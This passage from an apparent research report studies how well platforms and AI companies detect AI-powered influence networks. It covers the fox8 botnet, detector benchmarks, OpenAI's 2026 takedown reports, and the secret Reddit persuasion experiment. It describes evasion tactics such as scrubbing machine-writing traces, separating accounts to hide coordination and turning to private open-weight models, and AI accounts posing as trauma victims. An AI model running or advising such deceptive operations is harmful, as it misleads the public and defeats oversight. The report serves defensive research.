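Letting many people design the bots is another way to get variety. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes an Australian competition in which 108 student teams ran AI-powered bots in a fictional election with 4,000 simulated citizens. The bots produced about 7.1 million posts. The organisers know which team ran each bot, so researchers could use the posts to test whether detectors can separate dozens of rival operators. But the scoring rewarded engagement, so most teams posted in bulk, and nobody was assigned to catch the bots. The students who answered the surveys were no more confident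 about spotting bots afterwards than before.

Simulations give researchers true labels, which takedown archives lack. They also let researchers change one feature of a campaign and see which detectors stop working. But a detection rate from a simulation applies only to its invented operators and public, so researchers cannot use it in place of the unknown rate on a real platform.

### The fox8 botnet and machine-written text

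The best-known test on real accounts is in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search worked because operators had mistakenly let their software post whatever the model returned, including refusals.

The search found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most were probably innocent, since 76 of the 100 accounts the researchers checked appeared to belong to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. By looking for those links, the researchers identified 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet.

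The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, used photographs stolen from real people, and followed and replied to one another. The researchers found 1,205 refusals in the accounts' recent tweets, 81% of which were responses to requests for harmful or negative content. Others came after the operator asked ChatGPT to do things it could not do, such as browse Twitter.

These refusals are an unreliable clue today. Yang and Menczer expected operators to start filtering them out or to choose models that refused less often. Even in 2023 the phrase was a weak clue, since searching for it mostly found people talking about ChatGPT. All 1,140 accounts came from that original search, which would have missed any member of the botnet that had never posted the phrase.

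Yang and Menczer then tested whether existing tools would have found the accounts without this clue. Botometer, a widely used bot detector built before ChatGPT's release, rated nearly all of them as human-like. GPTZero, which is supposed to recognise machine-written text, gave their posts scores near zero, even the refusals that ChatGPT had almost certainly written.

A text detector from OpenAI did better. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and compared the botnet with 1,140 human accounts. The best cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.84. But they chose that cut-off using the same accounts they tested it on, and half of those accounts were bots.

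The result did not hold up on ordinary Twitter accounts. At the same cut-off, the detector flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts with suitable English tweets. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could firmly link to a language model. Many of the false alarms came from accounts with only one or two very short tweets. The detector scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60, although the cut-off was 52.7.

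Newer methods work better in laboratory tests. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined two tools that score text for statistical traces of machine writing. Using only those scores, the system correctly classified 82% of accounts in a test drawn from the fox8 botnet and its human comparison group, where guessing would get about half right. The researchers did not repeat Yang and Menczer's test on random accounts, so nobody knows whether the newer tools would produce fewer false alarms there.

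A detector can also learn the style of a particular model. In the TeleTwin study, a classifier trained on examples separated simulated posts from real ones by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. When the simulated posts were replaced with real posts from a few months earlier, the AUC was 0.66, so most of the difference came from the model's writing. A platform facing an unknown network may not have examples from the model that network uses. Even if it does, recognising the style would not show whether the writer was a deceptive operator or an ordinary person using a chatbot.

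### Automated accounts and easy benchmarks

Because fox8 was a single, carelessly run botnet, other researchers built their own accounts for testing. For *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected posts from 1,907 real users of six Reddit news forums and added 1,000 simulated users run by GPT-4o-mini. These bots spread false claims about wars and American politics while also discussing other news. The model wrote the posts and chose which comments to answer, and the researchers matched the bots' activity to levels typical of real users.

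Qiao and colleagues compared detectors on this dataset, BotSim-24, and on several older collections of bots. These are the accuracies for three of them, with TwiBot-20, a Twitter dataset from 2020, as the older collection:

| What the detector mainly uses | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity data (AdaBoost) | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Text (RoBERTa) | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Connections between accounts (BotRGCN) | 86.8% | 89.9% |

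The text detector's accuracy fell the most. A program that called every account human would do almost as well, because 66% of the accounts in BotSim-24 are human. Another text detector did worse than that, scoring 50.8%. The detector that used connections did slightly better on BotSim-24 than on the older data. These comparisons are rough, because the datasets come from different platforms and contain different shares of bots, but they suggest that AI-written posts conceal a bot better than AI-chosen interactions do.

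Even this pattern is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues got very different results from the same data. The three versions of the connection-based detector they tested on BotSim-24 were between 57% and 69% accurate. The two studies differed in how they prepared the data and split it into training and test accounts, which may explain part of the gap. When the details of a test can change a result this much, a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well the detector works.

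Wang and colleagues' own system did much better, with accuracies of 98.5% on the fox8 data and 97.5% on BotSim-24. They also tested it with one kind of information at a time:

| Information available to the system | fox8 data | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts, replies and reposts only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Scores for machine-written text only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
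| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |

The profile alone worked as well as everything combined, or better. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that profiles are a strong clue to automation, but a simpler explanation is the way researchers assembled the data. The human accounts in the fox8 data came from older collections, and their tweets predate ChatGPT by years. The bots came from 2023, and most of their profile descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency. A system could use these differences to separate the two groups without learning anything general about automation. In BotSim-24, it may have recognised how one simulation creates profiles.

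Wang and colleagues also split the accounts at random into training and test sets, so their system, like ALETHEIA, only had to find more members of a network it had already trained on. They did not test whether it can find new networks, which would require training it on one botnet and testing it on another.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* proposes making such tests harder by comparing the bots with people who post as often but do not coordinate with anyone, instead of with randomly chosen people. A detector that only recognised heavy users would then produce many false alarms in the laboratory, before a platform relied on it.

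### The missing test on removed networks

None of these studies tested a detector on AI-run accounts from a takedown report. The fox8 botnet is the closest case because it operated on a real platform, but Yang and Menczer found it themselves and had no private data to confirm who controlled it. They also could not be sure that ChatGPT had written all its posts.

The Israeli network in Meta's August 2026 report would suit such a test. If Meta put the network in its research archive, vetted researchers could compare the network's AI-written comments with those real people left on similar posts. They could then measure how many of the network's accounts each detector found and how many real people it wrongly flagged.

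Such a test would also update the evidence. The detector experiments used text generated by ChatGPT in early 2023 and by GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024. Today's models are far more capable, and the published scores do not measure how well detectors would recognise accounts that use them.

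## What AI companies can see

The detectors in those experiments examine posts that have already appeared. Investigators can also catch a network earlier, at the company that supplies its language model. If the operators use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, all their requests and the model's answers pass through the provider's systems.

### Requests, drafts and office work

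An AI company can see the instructions behind a fake account's posts, such as what kind of person to imitate, while readers see only the finished posts. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned users who wrote in Chinese and asked for comments that sounded as if Americans had written them. It banned others who wrote in Russian and told the model to hide any trace of Russian. Some asked for text without em-dashes, which many readers associate with ChatGPT.

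A single request usually proves little, since marketing agencies and political campaigns also want short comments in bulk. Operators are easier to identify when they ask the model to translate a manager's instructions or polish a progress report, because these documents can reveal targets, tactics and staff numbers. A team that used the model only to write ordinary-looking comments would be much harder to recognise.

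| Evidence | What the AI company sees | What the platform sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a persona or post | The full request | Nothing |
| Drafts | All of them, including those nobody used | Only what the accounts post |
| Code for running accounts | The request and the code | How the accounts then behave |
| Managers' instructions and work reports | Whatever operators paste in | Usually nothing |
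| Connection data | Logins to the AI service | Logins to the social media accounts |
| Live posts | Public ones that it manages to find | All posts on its own service |
| Audience | Public counts of views and followers | Who saw and answered posts on its own service |

OpenAI's investigators search public websites for a draft's text to learn where it went. Dates can support a match. In one case, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on October 26, 2025, and several news sites carried it the next day. Light editing doesn't prevent a match. Someone removed the em-dashes from another article before it appeared on a Ghanaian website, which garbled one sentence but left the rest recognisable.

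Searching online for an operation's drafts cannot find posts in private groups or posts that a platform has already deleted. OpenAI gives examples of matches but does not say what share of an operation's drafts it found. The closest it comes is one batch of seven tweets, six of which it traced to X accounts.

### OpenAI's reports from February to October 2026

OpenAI described nine influence operations in four reports. It rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. A Category 1 campaign stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts. A Category 3 campaign reached several communities on several platforms. Mainstream media carried Category 4 campaigns, and prominent people amplified those in Category 5.

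| Report | Operation and likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | "Trolling Stone" (Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere) | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| February | "No Bell" (Russia) | Articles and posts about Africa | Low 4 |
| February | "Fish Food" (Russia) | Posts in several languages | High 3 |
| February | "Cyber special operations" (China) | Progress reports | Not rated |
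| June | "Data Center Bandwagon" (China) | Comments, images, code and work reports | Not rated |
| June | "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| October | "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Internal reports | 5 |
| October | "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Articles, emails to editors and comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

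OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes "Trolling Stone", an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The operators ran Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and most of their fake commenters replied to the operation's own articles. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The Pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional news sites published some of the articles.

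"No Bell" was the African operation that OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta. It had little success on Facebook, where one Page had about 3,000 followers and three newer ones had almost none. It did better with news websites, where OpenAI found 53 articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed.

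The operation "Fish Food" wrote material for Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, and for accounts with no declared link to it. The six tweets that OpenAI traced came from this operation, and one prompt produced them all. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' existing audiences probably mattered more than the AI-written text. Six tweets are a small sample, but the shared prompt makes the comparison unusually clean.

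In the fourth case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who then became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report mentioned a hashtag, and OpenAI searched for it and found matching memes on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. OpenAI's models had apparently not generated any of the posts, so a search for text generated by those models would have missed them all.

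The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user also wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days.

A team running a persona network knows how many accounts it created and how many it lost, so complete and honest records would give the platforms' detection rate for that operation. However, OpenAI published no total for the anti-Takaichi accounts, and staff who report to a superior have reasons to exaggerate.

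### The June account that asked for automation

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes an operation called "Data Center Bandwagon". The users behind it were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote comments that blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills. For one series, they asked for comic strips about a grid operator's auctions, based on reporting by a real regional newspaper. OpenAI found the results on X, where probably fake accounts had posted them beside links to real news stories.

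The team also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. It had ChatGPT extract usernames from text, add X or YouTube links to them and format the results for spreadsheets, the sort of preparation needed before a script can handle many accounts.

One of the work reports that the team gave ChatGPT recommended that operators on Facebook build believable personas with everyday lifestyle posts, keep backup accounts, and have accounts interact so that their support looked natural. It also recommended running the accounts separately so that the platform would not notice the coordination. The plan was therefore meant to hide the signs of shared control that platform investigators rely on, and OpenAI could read it in the operators' own words.

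None of this amounts to an AI-run network. People chose the topics, and OpenAI doesn't describe a model deciding when an account should post. It also doesn't say whether the code worked or anyone used it. If the code worked, the operators could have run it for months without sending OpenAI another request.

An AI-run network that used a hosted model would probably be easier for the AI company to notice, because the model would have to make decisions continually. A Cambodian romance scam in the February report worked partly this way. It connected a chatbot to OpenAI's models through the API and had it pose as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers using ChatGPT then helped to extract the money. The Israeli network that automated its comments also depended on a commercial AI service, which Meta did not name.

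In "Tech and Tariffs", the second operation in the June report, users generated comments and cartoons that criticised American trade policy. Another group of accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, repeatedly amplified the X accounts that posted this material. None of these amplifying accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked the two groups because of the amplification and because accounts from both once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. X had apparently suspended all the accounts that quoted that post, independently of OpenAI.

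OpenAI has an interest in this subject because the operators attacked the company and the data centres it depends on. But it reported that neither campaign had gained much genuine engagement, whereas a company exaggerating the threat would be expected to report the opposite.

### The Burke Institute from both sides

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta removed. OpenAI's investigation started with some AI-generated social media posts that promoted the institute's website. The users who requested the posts wrote in Russian and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Meta found the part of the network on its platforms after reviewing information from OpenAI.

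| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed | An unspecified number of ChatGPT accounts | 24 Facebook and Instagram assets |
| AI-generated material | Posts, replies and logos for Telegram channels | Portraits and videos of invented staff |
| Activity found on | X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram | Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X |
| Spending | None reported | About $6,400 on ads |
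| Audience | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | About 200 followers for the Pages and 200 on Instagram |

Neither company could have seen the whole operation from its own data. The operators had not used the ChatGPT accounts to write the website's articles or country reports, and OpenAI does not mention the invented people on Instagram. Meta could see those people but not the Russian prompts. Neither company names the tool used to make the faces and videos.

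The audience figures also differ. From Meta's numbers alone, a reader would conclude that the institute reached almost nobody. The Telegram channels had far more followers, although not all the channels promoted the institute, and the same people may have followed several of them.

OpenAI had to look beyond its chat logs to investigate the website. It checked 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One was written by researchers at the Migration Policy Institute but carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute the site represented.

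Fortune (2026) found that some of the experts the institute listed had died before it was founded, and that archived copies of its site contained nothing published before October 2025. Some articles in OpenAI's sample were dated September, so the operators may have backdated them, or the archive may have missed them. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had also represented it, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

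### Planted articles and mass comments

On October 8, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), explains that the users behind "Bogus Bylines" ran two campaigns at once. In the first, they used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They also drafted emails offering the articles to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names, in 12 online outlets according to Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران*.

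An editor who received one of these emails would have seen a single freelance journalist. OpenAI could see the same group of users writing as all seven journalists. A social media platform would have seen neither the drafts nor the emails.

In the second campaign, the operators generated batches of social media comments that cast the United States as the aggressor and Iran as its victim, and questioned whether Israel could be trusted as an ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). The comments drew little engagement. OpenAI put them in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4, although the same people had used the same service to write both, and on the same conflict. The categories seem to have differed because of how the material was distributed, as with the "Fish Food" tweets.

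The number of articles somewhat overstates how many editors the operators fooled. It includes syndicated copies, as well as posts by one of the seven personas in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review community posts before publication. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify them.

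The operators of "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in the same report, used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign material. The operators controlled a research centre in Latin America through a fake persona. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees produced much of the centre's published work, apparently without knowing who employed them. A detector of machine-written text would have found little in that work because people had written it.

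The operators' reports also led OpenAI to events outside social media. In one report, they claimed to have sent Peruvian schools an email forged to look as if it came from the education authorities in Lima. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. This was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI could not rely on their reports without outside evidence.

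### Anthropic and Google

In April 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a case that is closer to an AI-run network than anything in OpenAI's 2026 reports. A commercial service used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote material for the personas and decided whether each should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, but people had designed the system and chosen its political aims. None of the content went viral, though the personas had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts.

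Six months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year, presumably this one, to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed report with making the connection possible. The actor had therefore continued its work after the 2024 ban ended its use of OpenAI's models.

Google can observe influence operations both as a platform and as an AI provider, since it runs YouTube and offers the Gemini models. In January 2025 it reported that influence operators used Gemini for tasks including research, translation and developing personas. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of this use.

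### What each company misses

Operators often combine several companies' models. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini and to modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian marketing operation that tried to make its videos with other companies' tools. So each provider sees only a few of an operation's tasks and may mistake a large operation for a small one.

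*Open-weight models* create a larger gap. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately, and no provider sees the requests. The Chinese user who was refused help with the Takaichi campaign wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it learned of the reported experiments only because someone shared documents about them with ChatGPT.

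These models can already do much of the work of running a persona network. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a version of Qwen2.5 to write their test campaigns on Telegram. An operator who wants a model to direct hundreds of accounts also has good reason to run it privately, because then no company can refuse a request or ban the operator. AI companies may therefore see less of the networks that use AI heavily than of those that use it lightly.

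Changes in where operators run their models can also distort the published totals. If a third of the networks that use one company's hosted model switch to private models, and the company keeps finding the same share of those that remain, its count falls by a third even though just as many networks are active.

The companies' reports use different formats, so readers can't simply add up their counts. Meta counts networks and gives the number of assets in each. OpenAI counts operations, usually gives them a name and a Breakout Scale category, and often says only that it banned a "cluster" or "set" of ChatGPT accounts. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Adding these operations to Meta's networks would count the Burke Institute twice, although researchers can sometimes use such overlaps to estimate a total.

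The count of 30 operations also has no denominator. In its February, June and August reports, OpenAI did not publish how many users it had screened, how many its systems had flagged or how many investigations it had opened. Google's figure of three quarters has the same weakness, because Google did not state the total amount of use.

Meta has published a partial breakdown for its own AI service, but it concerns hacking. Over about a month, nearly 92% of the prompts flagged by Meta's cyber misuse classifier involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Meta gave percentages but not the number of prompts flagged or screened.

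## Networks the platforms missed

A fake network may stay online because the platform has failed to detect it, or because the platform knows about it and has left it alone. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, because they see only active accounts either way. Some of these networks come to light when another company names them, the platform finds them years late, or outsiders expose them. Researchers have also planted or bought fake accounts and watched what happened to them.

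### Accounts that another company had named

On November 30, 2023, Meta named 90 X accounts connected to networks it had removed from its own services. It traced 85 of them to China, three to Iran and two to Russia. X could then act on these accounts without having to detect them itself. According to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, X had removed four of the 90 by February 16, 2024, when the Washington Post reported that the networks were still on the platform. About 12 days later, X suspended 81 more. Five were still active in late April, including all three Iranian accounts.

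X had acted on 4% of the named accounts after eleven weeks and on 94% after five months. These rates measure how X responded to a published list, not what share of the accounts it would have found by itself. If Meta listed only accounts that were still online, the list also left out any that X had already caught.

The Stanford researchers acknowledge that X may have disagreed with Meta, been unable to confirm its findings, or restricted the accounts in ways outsiders could not see. X did not have Meta's login data, so it had some reason to be cautious. But it suspended all but one of the remaining Chinese accounts soon after a newspaper wrote about them, which suggests that publicity mattered more than new evidence.

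The researchers also found 21 other accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network. One claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of about 4,000 people that nine of the named accounts also gave as their location. Its profile photograph apparently came from a real person's LinkedIn page, a common practice in the network. X had suspended 11 of the 21 at about the same time as the named accounts, so it had acted on accounts beyond Meta's list. The ten that survived are more likely to be accounts that X failed to detect, although outsiders had found them relatively easily from public posts.

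### Networks that Meta found late

A network's start and removal dates show how long it operated before the platform stopped it. Meta's March 2026 report covers six networks that the company removed in the last quarter of 2025. Start dates are available for four, one from The Record and three from Meta. The dates are vague, so the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays before removal, counting "early 2025" as January to March and summer as June to August.

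| Network | Began | Assets at removal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, targeting Azerbaijan | 2022 | 730 | 33 to 48 months |
| Russia (Ruposters), targeting about 20 countries | Early 2025 | 221 | 6 to 12 months |
| Iran, targeting the US | Summer 2025 on Facebook and Instagram | 304 | 1 to 7 months |
| Russia, targeting sub-Saharan Africa | August 2025 | 66 | 1 to 5 months |

All four networks were active at the end of September 2025, and Meta had not yet removed any of them. A count of takedowns that day would have missed all four, which had 1,321 assets between them by the time Meta acted. The public learned about them later still, in March 2026.

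The Iranian operation aimed at the United States had been running on X since 2024, at least nine months before Meta removed the part on its own platforms. A network that one platform catches quickly can therefore go undetected for much longer on another.

The delays also combine the time Meta took to notice a network with the time it took to investigate. Meta does not say when it first became suspicious, and it may sometimes leave accounts online while it looks for the rest of a network. The four cases are examples of late removal and do not give a detection rate. They probably also understate typical delays, because the table cannot include networks that nobody has found yet.

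### Networks that outsiders exposed

In July 2024, the US government acted against a Russian "bot farm" on X. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), staff at the Russian state broadcaster RT developed the bot farm and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used AI to create fictitious profiles, many of which supposedly belonged to Americans. Investigators obtained a warrant to search 968 accounts.

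The department added that X had voluntarily suspended the "remaining" accounts, so X must have removed some of the 968 earlier. The department did not say how many, so readers cannot tell whether X had caught most of the network or missed nearly all of it before the government made it public. The number would have given a detection rate for an AI-assisted network, although X could have removed the earlier accounts for unrelated reasons.

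Researchers and journalists have exposed many other networks:

- DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) analysed 3,634 automated accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda in Telegram channels used by people in occupied parts of Ukraine.
- Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection, told The Insider that it had identified more than 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at a German election.
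- The news outlet Agentstvo described a network on X that tried to weaken support for Armenia's prime minister before an election, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys unique bot network on X to influence Armenian elections* reported.

These cases show that outsiders can find activity that is still online, but not what share of all such activity the platforms miss. Researchers look where they have a lead or where an election is approaching, and they have little reason to write about accounts that a platform removed before anyone else noticed. A platform may also have been investigating a network already when an article about it appeared. Companies such as Cyabra have a commercial interest in finding fake accounts, and others can rarely check their totals.

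Platforms sometimes detect the activity too late. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) describes how automated accounts on X and Facebook posted meaningless-looking links that redirected readers to Russian propaganda sites. The platforms eventually blocked the links, so the operators needed a constant supply of new domains. A count of blocked links would look like successful enforcement even if every link had stayed up long enough to bring in readers.

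Leaks from the operators' side can expose a campaign without any detector. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* relays a Bloomberg report on internal documents that describe an alleged Russian campaign to influence search results and AI systems through fake reference websites, imitation news outlets and invented analytical centres. Much of such a campaign lies outside social media, so platform takedown reports would not cover it. A description of an operation's methods is only an example, unlike a complete record of its accounts.

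### Outages as natural experiments

If operators depend on one country's internet connection or one company's servers, an outage should silence their accounts all at once. Many people thought this was happening in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones struck three Russian data centres run by the technology company Yandex between October 7 and 11. Posts on X soon claimed that accounts run from Russia had vanished from communities supporting the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views in total.

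Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested these claims against data on the communities. On Sunday, October 11, 1,022 active accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, down 4% from the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. But Sunday totals in the previous 11 weeks had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters, and the clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

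The most frequently cited chart, from the internet company Cloudflare, did show a real collapse, but in automated traffic from Yandex's network, most of which comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. A Czech member of the European Parliament shared another chart, which showed activity around AfD falling by 30% and then 56%. The chart didn't include a platform or source, yet the newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim.

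Graphika's check makes it very unlikely that accounts dependent on those data centres dominated the AfD communities, but it does not rule out a smaller Russian presence. A network that wrote 5% of the posts could have disappeared without pushing the total outside its normal range, and operators who used other servers would have kept posting.

An earlier outage gave a more positive result. The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* describes a network that posted about British politics and, according to Cyabra, stopped posting for 16 days after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. A national outage is a stronger test than damage to one company's data centres because it affects far more operators. If an account claims to be British but stops posting whenever Iran is offline, that is good evidence that its operator is in Iran. But this mainly helps confirm suspicions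 about accounts someone is already watching, and it cannot show how many other networks a platform has missed.

### Bots that posted the word "test"

Researchers who create accounts themselves know exactly how many a platform should find. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Notre Dame-led test of this kind on X, Reddit, Mastodon, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok and LinkedIn. The researchers opened the accounts by hand, then had a script log in and post material generated by OpenAI's models. They watched the accounts from June 10 to July 31, 2024.

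Meta suspended three accounts on Facebook and three on Instagram before a fourth survived on each. Losing the Instagram accounts also cut off access to Threads. Threads later asked for a phone number but then let the bot continue. The researchers reported no suspensions on the other five platforms and concluded that all eight had failed to detect and stop their bots.

That conclusion is too harsh on Meta, which caught three of the four accounts on both Facebook and Instagram. A team that keeps trying until one account survives will eventually succeed against any platform that misses some accounts. The team would need four attempts on average if the platform caught 75% of such accounts, and ten if it caught 90%. A surviving bot therefore shows that the platform misses some accounts, but not what share it misses.

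The bots also did almost nothing wrong. For ethical and legal reasons, they did not interact with other users, and most of their posts consisted of the word "test". On Reddit, the bot posted only in a private forum the researchers had created. Radivojevic and colleagues suspect that Meta reacted to frequent logins during testing, and perhaps to missing profile photographs. An operator who logged in less often and added photographs might have lost fewer accounts, although spreading propaganda might have increased the losses.

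### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more realistic test without Reddit's knowledge, using AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content before a semi-automated account posted it, usually after a delay of at least ten minutes.

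The researchers created 34 accounts, which made 1,783 comments. Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media article. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling its owner. The forum's moderators listed the other 13 as still active when they made the experiment public in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

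Reddit therefore caught 62% of the accounts. With a sample of 34, the margin of error runs from about 45% to 76%. That range assumes each account was an independent test, but one team created them all, so a single shared mistake could have exposed many of them.

Reddit did not detect the network. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that the company's chief legal officer said it had not known about the experiment until afterwards. Reddit's filters had removed most of the accounts, but this did not lead the company to the operation behind them. If the researchers had not come forward, the 21 accounts would have counted as ordinary spam. The draft says that users never suspected that AI wrote the comments either.

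The network was unusually hard to recognise because its accounts had no message to promote and each argued against whatever the original poster believed. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the comments and found them spread across 1,515 discussions. The accounts therefore seldom appeared together, and investigators had little of the shared targeting that connects members of a propaganda network. Reddit might have been better able to detect a campaign that pushed one story.

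### Objections to the Reddit experiment

The researchers deceived people who had not agreed to take part. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed a personal or professional identity in 43% of the archived comments. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some replies, a model also inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

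The moderators said that the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the study had damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

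The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university considered the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication, but it formally warned the principal investigator and promised to coordinate with communities before future experiments. Reddit banned all the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped the study.

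The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. This is a good answer to the claim that persuasion research needs secret participants, but a downloaded copy does not help measure detection because it has no working spam filter. Reddit could test detection ethically by planting accounts in a forum whose members had consented, without telling the staff who look for fake accounts.

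### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can avoid inventing personas by buying engagement from existing sellers of fake-account services. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts did this between September and November 2025 for the NATO StratCom COE report *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). They set up 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought followers, likes, views, shares and comments for them. They then identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered the engagement and checked how many were still available after five weeks.

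| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Bought engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

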